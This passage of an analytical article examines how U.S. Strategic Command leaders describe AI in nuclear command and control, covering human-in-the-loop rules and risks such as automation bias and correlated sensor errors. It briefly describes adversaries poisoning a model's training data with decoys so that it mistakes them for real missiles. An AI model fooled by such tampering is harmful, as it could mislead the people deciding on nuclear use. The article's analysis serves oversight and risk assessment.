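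Cotton said he hoped that China and Russia understood the danger too. He objected to leaving humans out of decisions on both conventional and nuclear weapons, because a machine would not understand how its decision would affect the course of a conflict. By the same reasoning, if a computer cannot predict how an enemy will react to a strike, people have reason to doubt some of its advice, such as a ranking of possible strikes, even when the President makes the choice.

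### The October speech

Cotton addressed the subject more fully on 28 October 2024, in his keynote at the Department of Defense Intelligence Information System worldwide conference in Omaha. He said STRATCOM was developing "AI-enabled human-led decision support tools" so that leaders could respond to complex situations when time was short. He said AI would improve decision-making by processing large amounts of data, but "we must never allow artificial intelligence to make those decisions for us".

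Much of the speech was about problems with STRATCOM's data and software. Data came in incompatible formats, new software took a long time to get security approval, and staff still typed in information by hand. Cotton wanted automatic connections to the original sources, and asked the offices that owned data to treat it as common property. He said that without shared and trusted data, leaders might receive incomplete or contradictory information. AI alone would not solve this, because a model given contradictory reports needs some way to determine which are correct.

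He also asked for research into the risks, including unexpected behaviour, failures that spread from one AI model to others, and "indirect integration of AI into nuclear decision-making processes". He did not define indirect integration, but it presumably covers cases where AI is not installed in NC3 itself but helps produce reports that NC3 receives. For example, an intelligence agency might use a model to summarise satellite images, and STRATCOM's analysts might use the summary without knowing how the agency made it.

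Shortly before mentioning AI in the speech, Cotton said STRATCOM was exploring "all possible technologies, techniques, and methods" for modernising NC3. Admiral Correll used the same words in his 2025 written answers on NC3, so Correll may have had AI in mind, though he did not name it.

Some press reports changed the meaning of one passage by joining two sentences. In STRATCOM's transcript, Cotton says that "we must always maintain a human decision in the loop". The next sentence begins "To maximize the adoption of these capabilities" and says that the command must organise itself around data. *AI ‘Will Enhance’ Nuclear Command and Control, Says STRATCOM Boss* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2024) and *AI has role to play in protecting American nuclear C2 systems* (Breaking Defense, 2024) joined the two, so that the purpose of keeping a human in the loop became getting more AI adopted. *New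 STRATCOM Boss Stresses Deterrence in ‘Tech-Saturated’ World* (Air & Space Forces Magazine, 2025) repeated the joined version.

STRATCOM's punctuation is more likely to be right, because the passage that follows is about managing data. With that punctuation, Cotton presented human control as a limit on AI rather than a way to promote it. Some doubt remains because the transcriber had to judge by ear where sentences ended, and the transcript contains mistakes, such as "unattended consequences" for what was surely "unintended".

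### Options in minutes

Three weeks later, on 19 November, Cotton spoke at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. He had read a claim that he wanted AI to make the nuclear decision, and he told the audience "that's absolutely not what I said" (CSIS, *Sea, Land, Air, and NC3*, 2024). He wanted AI to help use the terabytes of data that his staff had no time to go through and that "would otherwise hit the floor". He named three uses for it: handling intelligence and surveillance products, tracking the status of his forces, and planning.

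As an example of planning, Cotton described a President telling the STRATCOM commander what he wants to achieve. Cotton said he would rather come back with options in a couple of minutes than in a couple of hours. The example fits a crisis slow enough for the President to ask for something the existing plans do not offer. It does not fit a missile attack already under way, when the President would have minutes at most and would presumably choose among plans STRATCOM had prepared in advance.

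Planning is also closer to the decision than the analysis of surveillance data Cotton had described in August, because software that helps produce options affects what the President thinks he can do about the enemy, rather than what he believes about it. Cotton may not have changed his mind between August and November, since he was answering different questions. He again ruled out a WOPR, and said the aim was not to have "a machine present forces" to the President. He evidently meant that officers would still present the options, even if software had helped prepare them.

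The moderator, Kari Bingen, asked how STRATCOM would apply the Defense Department's principles on responsible AI. Cotton said he was probably one of the first combatant commanders to write an authoritative document on the dos and don'ts of AI in his command. He did not describe its contents. The document would be better evidence than his speeches of what he allowed AI to do, because staff need to know details such as whether a particular tool may rank options or only list them.

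No one mentioned AI in the open session of Cotton's March 2025 hearing, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee transcript, though a classified session followed. Cotton used the phrase "decision space" again when Senator Rounds asked about a proposal to give up some military radio frequencies. He said losing early detection would take decision space away from leaders.

### What the rules require

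The 2022 Nuclear Posture Review's commitment to keep a human in the loop was Biden administration policy, and a later President can change it. The administration also tried to persuade other countries to make the same commitment, but China at first refused. Tarun Chhabra, a White House technology official, said in June 2024 that China had rejected the US position at talks in Geneva the month before, according to The Washington Times. Chinese officials argued that even discussing such systems with the United States would undermine deterrence.

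In October 2024, four days before Cotton's speech in Omaha, the White House issued a framework on AI in national security. It prohibited agencies from using AI to remove a human in the loop from actions critical to "informing and executing" a presidential decision to start or end the use of nuclear weapons. Because it included "informing," the rule also covered people whose work comes before the President's decision, such as those who assess a warning. The framework bound federal agencies but was not a statute. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the executive order that had called for the framework and ordered a review of the policies that had followed from that order, which left it unclear whether the prohibition still applied.

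In November 2024 President Biden and President Xi Jinping affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", in the words of CSIS's *PONI Live Debate*. This was a marked change from China's position in Geneva six months earlier. The statement was a political declaration, not a treaty, so it creates no legal duty and provides for no inspections. Even with inspections, compliance would be hard to verify, because an inspector who saw a launch officer at a console could not tell what the software was able to do. The statement also did not include Russia, which is thought to still operate Perimeter, a Cold War system that could launch missiles automatically if a nuclear strike killed the country's leaders, according to The Washington Times.

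In the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2025, which became law in December 2024, Congress made its own declaration that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards. It names three safeguards: how weapons function, checks that orders really come from the command authorities, and the principle of "positive human actions" in carrying out a President's decision. The declaration has more standing than a speech or a presidential statement because only Congress can repeal it. But "should" is weaker than "shall", and the declaration sets no penalty for ignoring it.

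These rules apply to different steps. The Biden–Xi statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. The act mainly covers what follows, when crews check and carry out an order, so it would be a reason not to let a computer turn the launch keys. Neither clearly applies to software that wrongly reports an attack or leaves an option off the President's list. Only the October framework addressed that part of the process directly, and its standing is in doubt. In March, *Modernizing Arms Control* (Guerra, 2025) was still calling for Congress to write human oversight into law, and described such a law as "essential but insufficient".

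### Correll's position in 2026

As commander, Correll has kept Cotton's position on human decisions but has made larger claims for AI than Cotton did. Salem (2026) reported in *STRATCOM* that Correll, speaking at STRATCOM's Deterrence Symposium in August 2026, listed the integration of AI and autonomous systems among the tasks the Pentagon was carrying out alongside NC3 modernisation. That month, at the intelligence-systems conference where Cotton had spoken in 2024, Correll said that the first nation to harness AI responsibly for sensing, analysis, planning, logistics and command and control would have a "profound, possibly existential advantage".

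GovCIO Media's *Stratcom Commander* reported how Correll thought AI could be used. It could flag signs of change long before a human analyst noticed them, giving leaders earlier warning. It could also support decisions and run wargames that quickly model possible missions. Correll said AI would not replace humans for key decisions, but the article does not specify which decisions are "key". The choice to launch certainly is. Judging that an attack is under way might be another, as might choosing which three options to show the President.

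He also said the United States was "not where we need to be yet" in putting new technology into use, and that programmes often failed to mature, so some of what he described is probably still only planned.

Correll also said that controlling information may become as important as controlling territory, according to Breaking Defense's *No such thing as a regional conflict anymore, STRATCOM chief says* (2026), and he warned that rival states were using deepfakes and AI-assisted influence campaigns to limit political leaders' choices. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, likewise argues that military competition increasingly centres on control of the "decision-space". If so, the data going into STRATCOM's AI tools will be a target. An enemy who cannot break into NC3 might instead set out decoys for satellites to photograph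 until a model learns to treat them as real missiles.

### How much does a human decision protect?

Air Force officials who favour AI in NC3 agree with its critics that the President must decide. The War Zone's *How The Military Wants AI To Help Control America’s Nuclear Arsenal* quotes Lieutenant General Andrew Gebara, the Air Force's deputy chief of staff for strategic deterrence, as saying that a human, the President, will always make the decision. Critics reply that this covers only the last step. The moderator of the CSIS debate described an emerging vision in which AI will influence nuclear decision-making "whether decision-makers realize it or not".

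For example, suppose software sorts 10,000 satellite images during a crisis and passes 20 to analysts. Most of the 20 show mobile missile launchers leaving their bases. The software has discarded a few images of launchers returning because clouds partly covered the view. The analysts check their 20 images carefully and report that the enemy is preparing to attack. The advisers and the President then reason sensibly from that report. People carried out every step after the first, but they couldn't correct the software's error because they never saw the discarded images.

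Supporters reasonably answer that the analysts could not have looked at 10,000 images anyway. Without the software, they would have picked some by habit or guesswork and left the rest unexamined, as Cotton said was happening to much of STRATCOM's data. It is therefore fairer to compare the software with an overworked staff than with one that sees everything. But a single model may make the same mistake everywhere it is used, while analysts working separately will tend to miss different things. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration* adds that large models are opaque, so an attacker's tampering can spread through them unnoticed.

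Guerra also warns of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's output even when there are reasons to doubt it. Time pressure probably makes this worse, because accepting a result takes seconds and checking it takes minutes. People have caught serious computer errors before. On 9 November 1979, screens at the North American air defence headquarters in Cheyenne Mountain showed a large Soviet missile attack, because data from a training exercise had got into the live warning system. Officers checked with the sensor sites, which had detected no missiles, and concluded that the alarm was false. This check worked because the sites' data had not passed through the faulty system. If AI processed the data at every site, a similar check might only repeat the error.

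The supporters' claim that AI would reduce false alarms may not hold if the same model processes data from two sensors. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an infrared satellite and a radar, the two independent sources for a warning, each give a false alarm on one day in 1,000, for unrelated reasons. Both will do so on the same day about once in a million days. Now suppose AI makes each sensor ten times more reliable, so that their separate errors coincide only once in 100 million days, but a flaw in the shared model produces a false attack in both feeds on one day in 100,000. False alarms from the combined system are then about ten times as frequent as before, even though each sensor has improved. Engineers could reduce the problem by using separate models for the two sensors, built by separate teams from different data, though that would cost more.

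The two sides also disagree about whether AI would give the President more time to decide. Supporters expect it to, because analysis would be faster. Guerra lists less time to make decisions among the risks of AI, and considers this danger especially acute between the United States and China because they distrust each other. Both effects are possible. If only one country can plan a strike in minutes, its President can spend the hours saved on deliberation, but once both can, each has to allow for the other acting within minutes and may feel pressure to decide sooner.

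Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* notes that many experts who expect AI to be destabilising also see ways it could help stability. So it is more useful to debate particular tools than AI in general. Software that assesses warnings would mislead people about an attack if it failed, unlike software that predicts when a radio will need repair.

The Federation of American Scientists proposal follows this reasoning in calling on STRATCOM, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA and other offices to write a standard method for assessing the risks of AI in NC3, with stricter oversight where a failure could directly cause escalation or weaken the credibility of deterrence. An official quoted by The War Zone likewise said that thorough testing, validation and oversight could reduce some of the risks. Testing will be hardest for warning software, because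 a model that performs well on simulated attacks may fail in a real crisis that nobody simulated.
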